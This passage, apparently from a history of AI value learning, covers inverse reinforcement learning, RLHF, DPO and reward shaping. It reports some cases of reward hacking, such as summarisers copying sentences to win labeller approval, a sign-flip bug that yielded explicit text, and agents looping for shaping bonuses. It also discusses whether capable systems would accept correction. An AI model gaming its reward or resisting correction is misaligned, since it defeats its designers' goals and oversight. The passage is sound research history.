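Another person gets +4 at once and only −2 later, and weighs both equally, so the doughnut is worth +2 to them and they go in too. A learner that sees only the visit to the shop can't tell the two people apart. If it assumes that people maximise their total reward, it will bring doughnuts to both.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that allows for both explanations. It assigns probabilities to combinations of what a person likes, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future and how randomly they act. It can also model people who foresee their own weakness. Such a person might take a longer route to a vegetarian cafe to avoid passing a doughnut shop, which someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have no reason to do.

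In one test, a simulated agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the longer route. The learner estimated a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the cafe, whereas a model without this bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% (plus or minus seven percentage points) chose the cafe. People were almost evenly divided, and their agreement with the learner doesn't show that either was right. The researchers wanted a better standard than human guesses.

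In a 2017 blog post, "Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning", Steinhardt and Evans listed more ways that a wrong model of human behaviour can mislead a learner. If someone walks to a cafe and finds it closed, the learner may infer that they wanted a walk. In the main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After six days of watching her relax, a standard learner was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident of this.

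Predicting someone's actions more accurately doesn't necessarily help a learner infer their goals. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors elsewhere would make it less accurate than the first model, and a learner that picks the best predictor would then choose the wrong goal.

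### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that this doesn't work for inferring human values. They split a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into actions. The table gives four such pairs for the person who regrets the doughnut.

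| Planner | Reward | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what they do |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything but what they do |
| Ignores the reward and repeats the recorded behaviour | 0 for everything | Nothing |
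| Gives in to temptations that are close by | −2 in total for a doughnut | To avoid doughnuts |

All four pairs produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argued as follows:

1. Every pair generates the behaviour, so no pair can have a much shorter program than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer who has the behaviour can construct any of the first three pairs with a few more lines. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
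3. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and also takes only a few lines. Every sensible pair therefore has an opposite that is about equally simple.
4. A sensible pair has to describe human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore probably more complex than the first three.

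The fourth step is a conjecture. The second and third depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer takes one character. But the third step is enough to show that a preference for short programs can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the learner knows everything the person would do. Amin and Singh's mazes resolve a different ambiguity.

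Evans and colleagues' learner avoids this result because they specified which biases it should look for. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The result therefore rules out learning values from behaviour and simplicity alone, but adding a few modest assumptions might be enough.

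### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (ICML 2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether a neural network could learn how a person plans, so that nobody would have to list the person's biases. Learning the planner could give a better estimate of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network needed an approximate planner instead of an exact one, and the approximation reduced accuracy by far more than learning improved it. They concluded that for the foreseeable future, learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

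A known bias can even help a learner infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, gives an example with two prizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids both prizes, so the learner can't tell which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person goes for the prize they like better, which reveals their preference. This works only if the learner knows that the person is overoptimistic.

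*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines learners that are wrong about which options a person had. Steinhardt and Evans had also described this problem. If a learner wrongly assumes that a taxi was available to someone, it may infer that they dislike taxis. The 2021 paper cites their blog post.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, replace the biased person with one who is still learning how to act. They assume either that the person's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time or that their choices eventually become noisily rational. For each case, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that other guarantees are impossible.

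### Which errors IRL can tolerate

All models of human behaviour are somewhat wrong, so IRL users need to know how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this exactly for the three most common models. They assumed unlimited data and used two tests of whether an inferred reward was good enough. The weaker test requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

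| Assumed model of the person | Errors tolerated on the weaker test | Errors tolerated on the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | Fails even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality: better actions are more likely, with probability proportional to e^(βQ) | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best ones are the most likely | A wrong value of β |
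| Maximum causal entropy: balances reward against keeping options random | A group with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Q is the total reward a person can expect if they take an action and then behave optimally, and β measures how reliably they choose the better action. Similar models underlie most methods of learning from people's comparisons. The Boltzmann model passes the weaker test for many kinds of careless mistakes, but it fails for the person at the doughnut shop, because at the door they are more likely to take the worse action.

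None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount on later rewards. Suppose a learner assumes that people multiply next year's rewards by 0.9. For them, losing 9 points now and getting 10 next year would cancel out, since −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. The learner therefore can't tell whether the true reward includes this trade, and has no reason to think it matters. But if people really multiply by 0.5, the trade is worth −9 + 0.5 × 10 = −4 to them. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers usually pick the discount somewhat arbitrarily. The models are equally sensitive to mistakes about how actions change the world.

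These results require exact equivalence, so a nearly correct discount might still give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of distance between rewards. They found that even a slight error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Both papers are theoretical and don't measure how often IRL fails on real human data.

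The first paper won an Outstanding Paper award at AAAI in 2023, when the conference accepted 1,721 of 8,777 submissions, according to the University of Oxford's *Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI23 Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, explained the results under the paper's title. The 2024 paper appeared at ICLR.

### Who stated a safety motive

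Armstrong and Mindermann were openly motivated by the problem of keeping powerful systems in line with human values, and their funders included MIRI and a programme on AI safety research. Steinhardt and Evans were interested in IRL because Russell had proposed it as a way for machines far more powerful than people to learn human values.

The paper by Evans and colleagues had a grant from the Future of Life Institute and American military research money, and its examples are social networks, music services and travel planning. A reader could take it for ordinary machine learning from its motive alone or for safety research from its funding alone. *Choice Set Misspecification* lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's safety centre at Berkeley, in its acknowledgements and had some support from the US Navy's research office.

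Safety writing gave Amin and Singh a new reason to care about a problem they were already working on. In January 2016 they motivated the problem with the examples of psychologists studying mice, marketers studying website visitors, and autonomous vehicles. In May 2017 Amin and colleagues added AI safety as a motive and cited Bostrom, the 2015 research priorities and "Concrete Problems", which had come out in the meantime. They remarked that such articles mostly discuss broad ethical concerns and research directions, whereas their own paper offers mathematics and algorithms. Their funding came from the National Science Foundation and a University of Michigan fellowship.

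Armstrong and Mindermann in turn cited the 2016 paper and added human irrationality to the two kinds of ambiguity that Amin and Singh had named. Later theorists drew on both sides. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) cites both papers from Amin's group, as does *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also cites a paper on ambiguous rewards by Skalse, Russell and others. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) cites Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper. By then, theorists could use these results without sharing the concern about advanced AI.

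### Copying behaviour instead of explaining it

Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL. Some researchers use it to learn what a person really wants. Others use it to train a machine to perform a demonstrated task, and for them the inferred reward only has to help the machine imitate the demonstration.

A well-known method of the second kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains two neural networks against each other. One learns to distinguish the person's actions from the machine's, and the other controls the machine and learns to produce actions that the first misclassifies as the person's. If training succeeds completely, the first network can no longer distinguish them and gives every action the same score, so it contains no information about what the person wanted.

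Imitating the person is a sound choice when the person does the task well and the machine will work in the same environment with the same available actions. A machine that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the person does will earn the same reward, whatever the reward function is. This guarantee resembles Abbeel and Ng's from 2004 but doesn't need a list of features. It also doesn't need a model of human rationality, so the modelling errors described in this section can't affect it.

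Copying a person fails when the machine has to do better than that person or work somewhere new. Steinhardt and Evans doubted that recordings of drivers in the 1930s would be much use to a self-driving car. IRL can do better than copying if its model of the person is right, but worse if the model is wrong. In one of their examples, Alice procrastinates on a task. An assistant that copied her would finish it on the ninth day, while one that used IRL with a good model of procrastination would start at once. But an assistant that assumed she was rational and took over after six days would never do the task, because it would have concluded that she didn't care about it.

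Some successors to GAIL also tried to recover a usable reward. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2018) aimed to learn rewards that would still work after the environment changed. This again raised the question of whether the inferred reward was right, which imitation had avoided. Skalse and Abate showed that, if no rewards are ruled out in advance, none of the three standard models of human behaviour can guarantee the right behaviour after such a change, even when the model is correct. Ruling out some rewards in advance can sometimes help.

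Language models are also first trained to imitate people, by predicting text that people wrote. They learn people's mistakes and bad habits along with their aims. Inferring a writer's goals from text would avoid one difficulty in Skalse and Abate's analysis, because the effect of choosing a word is known exactly, namely that the word is added to the text so far. The difficulty returns in conversation, where the learner must also predict the other person's reply. In both cases, the learner still needs a model of how the writer's goals lead to their words.

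IRL is easier when researchers apply it to the language model itself, to work out what its training rewarded. They can read the probability of every word the model might choose and test it in as many situations as they like, much as Amin and Singh did with mazes. But they still have to assume that training made the model good at earning its reward. If it didn't, they face the same problem as with people and may mistake a failure of training for a goal.

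## Learning rewards from comparisons: from simulated robots to language models

Demonstrations only help when somebody can do the task. A person can't show a four-legged robot how to walk by walking, but most people can watch two attempts and tell which is better. Comparisons spread further than any other way of learning a reward from people. Researchers in robotics and machine learning were using them by 2012 for practical reasons. In 2017 a team with safety concerns made them work with deep learning, and by 2023 they were a standard part of building chatbots. The standard method keeps the comparisons and the learned reward but leaves out most of what CIRL had added, such as a machine that is unsure of its goal and asks about it.

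### Trainers and rankings before 2017

In TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, a person watches an agent and scores its actions. The agent learns to predict the scores and picks actions it expects to score well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts TAMER among the first methods that resemble today's. In 2011 Patrick Pilarski, Richard Sutton and others used human feedback to train the controller of an artificial limb.

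People find it hard to give consistent scores, so other researchers asked them only which of two behaviours was better, an approach that became preference-based reinforcement learning. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues gave it a formal framework in 2012, and Christian Wirth and Fürnkranz surveyed the field in 2013. Riad Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole runs of an agent, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Their continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). Aaron Wilson and colleagues used short clips instead of whole runs, but the comparisons came from a simulated person. Another group applied preference learning to dialogue systems as early as 2012.

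None of this work had a stated safety motive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) list ten such papers and acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's. They scaled it up to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to game-playing agents that worked from the screen with no hand-coded features.

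### How the 2017 method works

The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, did have a safety motive. Someone who wants a robot to scramble an egg can't easily write a reward for it, and a rough approximation invites reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues connected this difficulty with concerns about misaligned objectives and cited Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems". Their agent learns as follows:

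1. The agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random.
2. The program cuts the recordings into clips of one or two seconds and picks pairs to show to a person.
3. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
4. A reward model, which is a neural network that predicts how good a behaviour is, learns to predict these choices.
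5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward.

All the steps run at the same time, so the person soon judges behaviour that the agent learned from earlier answers.

The fourth step needs a formula that connects rewards with choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives

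P(person prefers A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. In the street example, the person's reward was 2 for waiting behind the cyclist and 1 for passing wide and fast, a gap of 1, so the formula predicts that they choose waiting 73% of the time. Squeezing past had a reward of −6, so the gap from waiting is 8 and the predicted rate of choosing waiting rises to 99.97%. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so the team also assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 99.97% to 95%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

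Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As in IRL, the data do not determine the reward's zero point, so the team rescaled the rewards to a fixed average and spread.

The experiments used standard tasks with a known reward, which the team hid from the agent. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the score. Contractors given one or two sentences of instructions made the comparisons for these tasks, and the researchers taught the new behaviours themselves.

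| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning in most, but usually short of the true reward |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
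| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of background confused it |

In one driving game, people's answers worked better for training than the real score. The score rewards overtaking, which an untrained agent rarely does by accident, but the contractors also favoured clips in which the agent got closer to the car ahead. In Qbert, where short clips are confusing, the agent trained on people's answers never got past the first level. Overall, people saw less than 1% of what the agents did. The team estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

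When the team collected all the answers at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, a simple tennis game, one agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally endlessly.

The choice of questions mattered less. The team trained three reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. The team considered this selection method a crude approximation and thought a learner should ideally estimate how much each answer would be worth, as an ideal robot in a CIRL game would. They also described their whole method as a special case of CIRL in which the human's only move is to state a preference. This description is the clearest link between CIRL and the method that became popular.

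### From robots to text

Two years later, a team at OpenAI that again included Paul Christiano applied the method to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started with GPT-2, a model trained to continue text from the web. People read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the happiest or the most vivid. After tuning on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote vivid continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

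A reward model is reliable only for text like the text it was trained on, and a strong optimiser soon leaves that range. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, an idea they took from research on dialogue systems:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)).

Here x is the prompt, y the model's text, r the reward model's score, π the model in training, ρ the original model, and β the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model produced gibberish that scored highly. If β is 0.1 and the model in training is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a summary, the penalty is 0.1 × log 1,000, or about 0.69.

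Summaries were harder, and the model learned what the labellers rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted. With 60,000 choices from labellers, it learned to copy whole sentences from the source and skip the greetings. Labellers preferred its summaries of forum posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summaries. The team suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

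In an even clearer example, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model wrote fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model was writing only sexually explicit text by the time the researchers woke up.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put much of their effort into training labellers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their work. The labellers came to agree with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The first model's summaries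 were longer, which explained part of its advantage but not most of it. Too much training against the reward model made the summaries worse.

The third step was to cover everything that customers asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning trained InstructGPT to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released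 later that year, used the same method with slightly different data collection.

### Direct Preference Optimization

By then the procedure involved several large networks and a reinforcement learning algorithm that was hard to keep stable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives, in three steps, a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

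First, it was already known which model is best under a given reward r and the penalty above. It is the original model, reweighted towards answers with a high reward:

π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use.

Second, the same equation gives the reward if the best model is known:

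r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Third, the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. The probability that someone prefers one answer therefore depends only on how likely the new model and the original are to write each answer. Developers can train the language model directly to make the recorded choices probable, much as they would train a reward model.

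Suppose β is 0.1 and the model should predict a 73% preference for the better of two answers, which requires a reward gap of 1. The odds of the better answer over the worse one must then rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For answers of a hundred words, a change of only about 10% per word could produce that rise.

With GPT-4 as judge, the new method's summaries of the forum posts were rated above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard reinforcement learning. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred the new one 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. According to Lambert, no influential model used the method for several months, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the model at each training step). It then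 dominated openly published work through 2024, because groups without OpenAI's resources could afford it.

### What the method kept and what it lost

Each version made the training easier to run, and most of the simplifications removed something that value-learning research had considered important.

| Work | Human judgements | Reward | Who or what picks the questions | When people answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
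| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 700–5,500 comparisons per task | Average of three networks | Disagreement among the networks | Throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 5,000–60,000 choices among four | One network | Random samples | Before or throughout training |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | About 65,000 comparisons | One network | Samples from several models | In large batches |
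| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | One network | Customers' and labellers' prompts | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Existing collections | Implicit in the language model | Whoever made the collection | Before training |

Uncertainty about the reward was the first of these ideas to be dropped. Even the 2017 agent used it only to choose which questions to ask, and otherwise maximised the average of its three networks' predictions as if that were the goal. The off-switch robot lets a person decide whether to switch it off because it might be wrong about the reward, and the 2017 agent had no equivalent behaviour. The penalty for straying from the original model addresses a concern also raised in Inverse Reward Design, that a reward can be trusted only near the situations it came from. But the penalty limits how far the model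 moves whether or not the reward is doubtful, and it gives the finished system no reason to ask people questions.

Researchers next stopped asking labellers questions during training, for practical reasons. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting answers while the model learned made the software complicated and errors hard to trace, and that a bad labeller's answers could enter the training before anyone noticed. They recommended collecting answers in large batches and noted that established methods for choosing informative questions would work well with such batches, but none of the later papers in the table made choosing questions this way part of its method.

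RLHF reduced the model of the human to the Bradley–Terry formula. Like the Boltzmann model in IRL, the formula allows for careless mistakes, but not for a labeller who is misled by a confident tone or who picks an answer to teach the model something. Lambert and colleagues noticed that papers on RLHF rarely mention IRL, although both methods infer a reward from what people do. They attributed this mainly to the engineering route by which RLHF developed. IRL researchers who had worked on human irrationality therefore had results that applied to RLHF, but few people building chatbots were reading them.

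Some later systems no longer used human labellers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), people supply written principles, and a language model uses them to compare answers.

### Where the safety citations went

The reference lists of the first three papers show a sharp change after 2017.

| Paper | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | "Concrete Problems" | CIRL | Preference-based reinforcement learning before 2017 | Safety proposals from 2018 |
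|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The 2018 proposals include *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and a plan in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone. Both came from researchers at the companies that had developed the 2017 method. Each new paper mainly cited recent work by colleagues, so citations to the early safety literature and the early preference literature disappeared together. Stiennon and colleagues instead traced their reward model to the methods that search engines use to rank results.

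The safety motive persisted despite the missing citations. Christiano co-wrote all the papers in this line from 2017 to 2022. The 2019 paper calls the work important for both capability and safety, and the 2020 paper is partly motivated by the worry that more powerful systems will make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues cite Bostrom when they admit that their approach doesn't directly address the problems of superhuman systems. They cite a 2015 theoretical paper by Soares and others as an example of how abstract alignment research used to be. Both citations show that they knew the early literature and had chosen to work differently, so a simple citation count would wrongly suggest that this literature was coming back.

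The Direct Preference Optimization paper came from Stanford researchers whose stated aim was to simplify training. Its introduction cites the InstructGPT paper when it mentions systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable". By 2023, then, a mainstream paper could take its safety motive from a paper about a commercial product. The Direct Preference Optimization paper also discusses work on preference-based reinforcement learning from before 2015, which the 2019 and 2020 papers had left out.

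The word "alignment" changed meaning. In language processing it had long meant matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation. In the CIRL paper, "value alignment" meant making machines safely helpful. Ouyang and colleagues called a model aligned if it acts on its user's intentions, including unstated ones such as not being lied to. They added that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to "human values" in general. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

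Later papers often used "alignment" even more narrowly. The term had meant keeping powerful machines under control, but in many papers it came to mean making chatbots answer the way people like. Rafailov and colleagues measured success mainly by how often a judge preferred a model's answers. Another 2023 paper, LIMA, proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its initial training, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use. Lambert thinks this is wrong, because later training can also improve reasoning, but he too describes preference training as largely a matter of style.

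### Safety success or capability work

People who count RLHF as a success for safety research can point out that the researchers who scaled it up said from the start that they wanted machines to pursue complicated human goals, and that nearly every leading language model came to be trained with their method. It also made the models better behaved in some respects. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

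Ouyang and colleagues worried about an "alignment tax", meaning that a safer model might be worse at other tasks, which would tempt developers to skip the safety training. InstructGPT did get worse on several public tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the new training. The method also appealed to companies with no interest in long-term risk, because it improved the product more than making the model a hundred times larger did.

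Critics object that a method that turns a text predictor into a popular product also brings more money and competition into AI development. InstructGPT was trained to be helpful and usually followed instructions even when that was harmful. When users asked for toxic text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. Lambert expects people to remember RLHF as the step that led companies to invest in reinforcement learning for large models, which is an effect on capability.

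Christiano answered some of these criticisms in an early 2023 post, "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research". He regarded RLHF, which trains a system to do more of what people judge to be good, as the simplest approach worth trying. He expected it to fail where people can't evaluate the consequences of what a system does, and wanted researchers to reach those harder problems sooner. He also thought the work had sped up AI only modestly, because imitation and other quick fixes could have achieved much of what it did.

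There is some evidence that other researchers would have applied reward learning to language models anyway. Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019, at the same time as the OpenAI team but independently. Researchers in translation and dialogue had also used human feedback as a reward by then. This weakens the case for blaming safety researchers for giving the industry the method, and equally the case for crediting them, although none of these other projects trained a general assistant.

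"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2023), a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, separates problems that better engineering could solve, such as careless labellers, from problems that no version of RLHF can solve alone. For example, people can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, and a single reward can't represent the conflicting values within a society. Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards. Lambert and colleagues raised a related objection, that human preferences change over time and have no clear optimum. They also complained that companies rarely released their reward models or tested them rigorously, although developers encode values in these models.

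The off-switch game suggests testing whether a machine accepts correction because it is unsure of its goal, which is a stricter test than either side's account of the history offers. RLHF can train a model to sound modest and follow instructions, and developers can train it again when it misbehaves. But the modesty and obedience are learned habits that last only as long as the training holds. RLHF is good evidence that people can teach machines goals that nobody can write down, which was an open question in 2015, but it provides little evidence about whether a more capable system would defer to people.

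### Beside training on checkable answers

By 2026, RLHF was one part of a longer training process. Lambert, who helped build several of the models he describes, divides the training that follows pretraining on web text into three kinds. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. Preference training, which includes RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization, then improves its style and its judgement in matters that are hard to define. The newest is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Lambert and colleagues coined this name in 2024 for a small final stage that used about 10,000 prompts, after a stage that used about a million preference pairs.

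The balance then shifted quickly. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the new method famous, took about 147,000 hours of processor time, around 5% of what its initial training took. By 2026, a single experiment on scaling up such training could use up to 100,000 hours. Some developers now train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then have a final model learn from them all. Lambert reports that most new ideas come from training on checkable answers, although this training builds on the tools and experience of RLHF.

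The two methods are often used together. In the last stage of R1's training, rewards came from checkable answers for reasoning problems and from learned reward models for general conversation. Preference learning was meant for tasks like conversation, where nobody can write a program that checks, for example, whether advice to a nervous speaker was kind. But a checking program is also a hand-written reward, and a model can pass every test in it without writing the software its user needed.

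## Reward misspecification: from failure reports to a standard term

Reinforcement-learning researchers reported problems with hand-written rewards in the 1990s, and by 1999 they had a partial mathematical remedy. In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presented reward hacking as a general research problem without citing that earlier work, and the term caught on. Ten years later, people who train language models use the term routinely, but most of the remedies proposed in 2016 never became standard practice.

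### Circling bicycles and reward shaping

If an agent gets a reward only at the end of a long task, it may never reach the end by chance, and then it learns nothing. Engineers therefore add small rewards along the way. They call this reward shaping, after the way trainers teach a dog a trick in stages.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point", because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

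Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes this result and simplifies it to four places in a row, with a goal beyond the last one. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still costs 1. Each round trip gains a point, so the agent does best by going back and forth for ever.

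The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the bonus for moving from s to s′ to

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. If the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discount, a step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3. With a discount, the potential of every later state enters the total once with a plus and once with a minus, so the bonuses over a whole run add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

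In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) describes a robot footballer that received a bonus for getting the ball, kept touching the ball and never tried to score. Parr says that after the 1999 paper, "everybody changed how they do shaping". Theorists have also kept extending the 1999 paper's result. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

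Stuart Russell co-wrote the 1999 paper, so he had studied a form of reward hacking well before he wrote about AI risk. The theorem only stops hints from spoiling the original reward, and it doesn't help a designer check whether that reward was right. In the street example, where the designer forgot to penalise close passes, a car with potential-based hints would still pass too close to the cyclist.

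### Rewards that differ from the designer's goal on purpose

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) fixed a measure of success, tested thousands of rewards, and called a reward optimal if agents trained on it did best on that measure. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. It scored a point for each step on which it wasn't hungry and nothing for drinking. Yet of the 3,240 rewards tested, every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone included a penalty for thirst.

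Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, complained that researchers seldom ask whether an agent's goals should match its designer's. They argued that an agent with limited abilities often does better with different goals. In their clearest example, an agent looks for worms in three dead-end corridors and can see a worm only when on the same square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
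|---|---|
| Moves at random | 600 |
| Gets a reward only for eating worms | About 1 |
| Also gets a reward for actions it hasn't tried recently | 7,450 |
| Remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 11,530 |

The designer's goal was for the agent to eat worms, but an agent rewarded only for eating them ate hardly any. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that the benefit of using a different reward disappears as the agent's limitations are removed. Safety writers worried about these less limited agents, for which a gap between the reward and the goal would be dangerous rather than helpful. The two concerns are compatible, because a bonus that helps a weak agent pursue the goal can also let a stronger agent earn reward without achieving it.

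The optimal-reward work kept its own following among reinforcement-learning researchers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a 2021 paper on which tasks a reward can express, bases its imagined designer and agent partly on Singh and Sorg. *The Reward Problem* (2024) uses Singh's question to introduce its own and quotes a 2007 remark that designing a reward takes a lot of trial and error.

### A research problem for machine learning

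Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted machine-learning researchers to work on accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend. They were at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought talk of superintelligence was unnecessary for this purpose and could make the discussion too speculative. Their running example is a robot that cleans offices, and it illustrates five problems:

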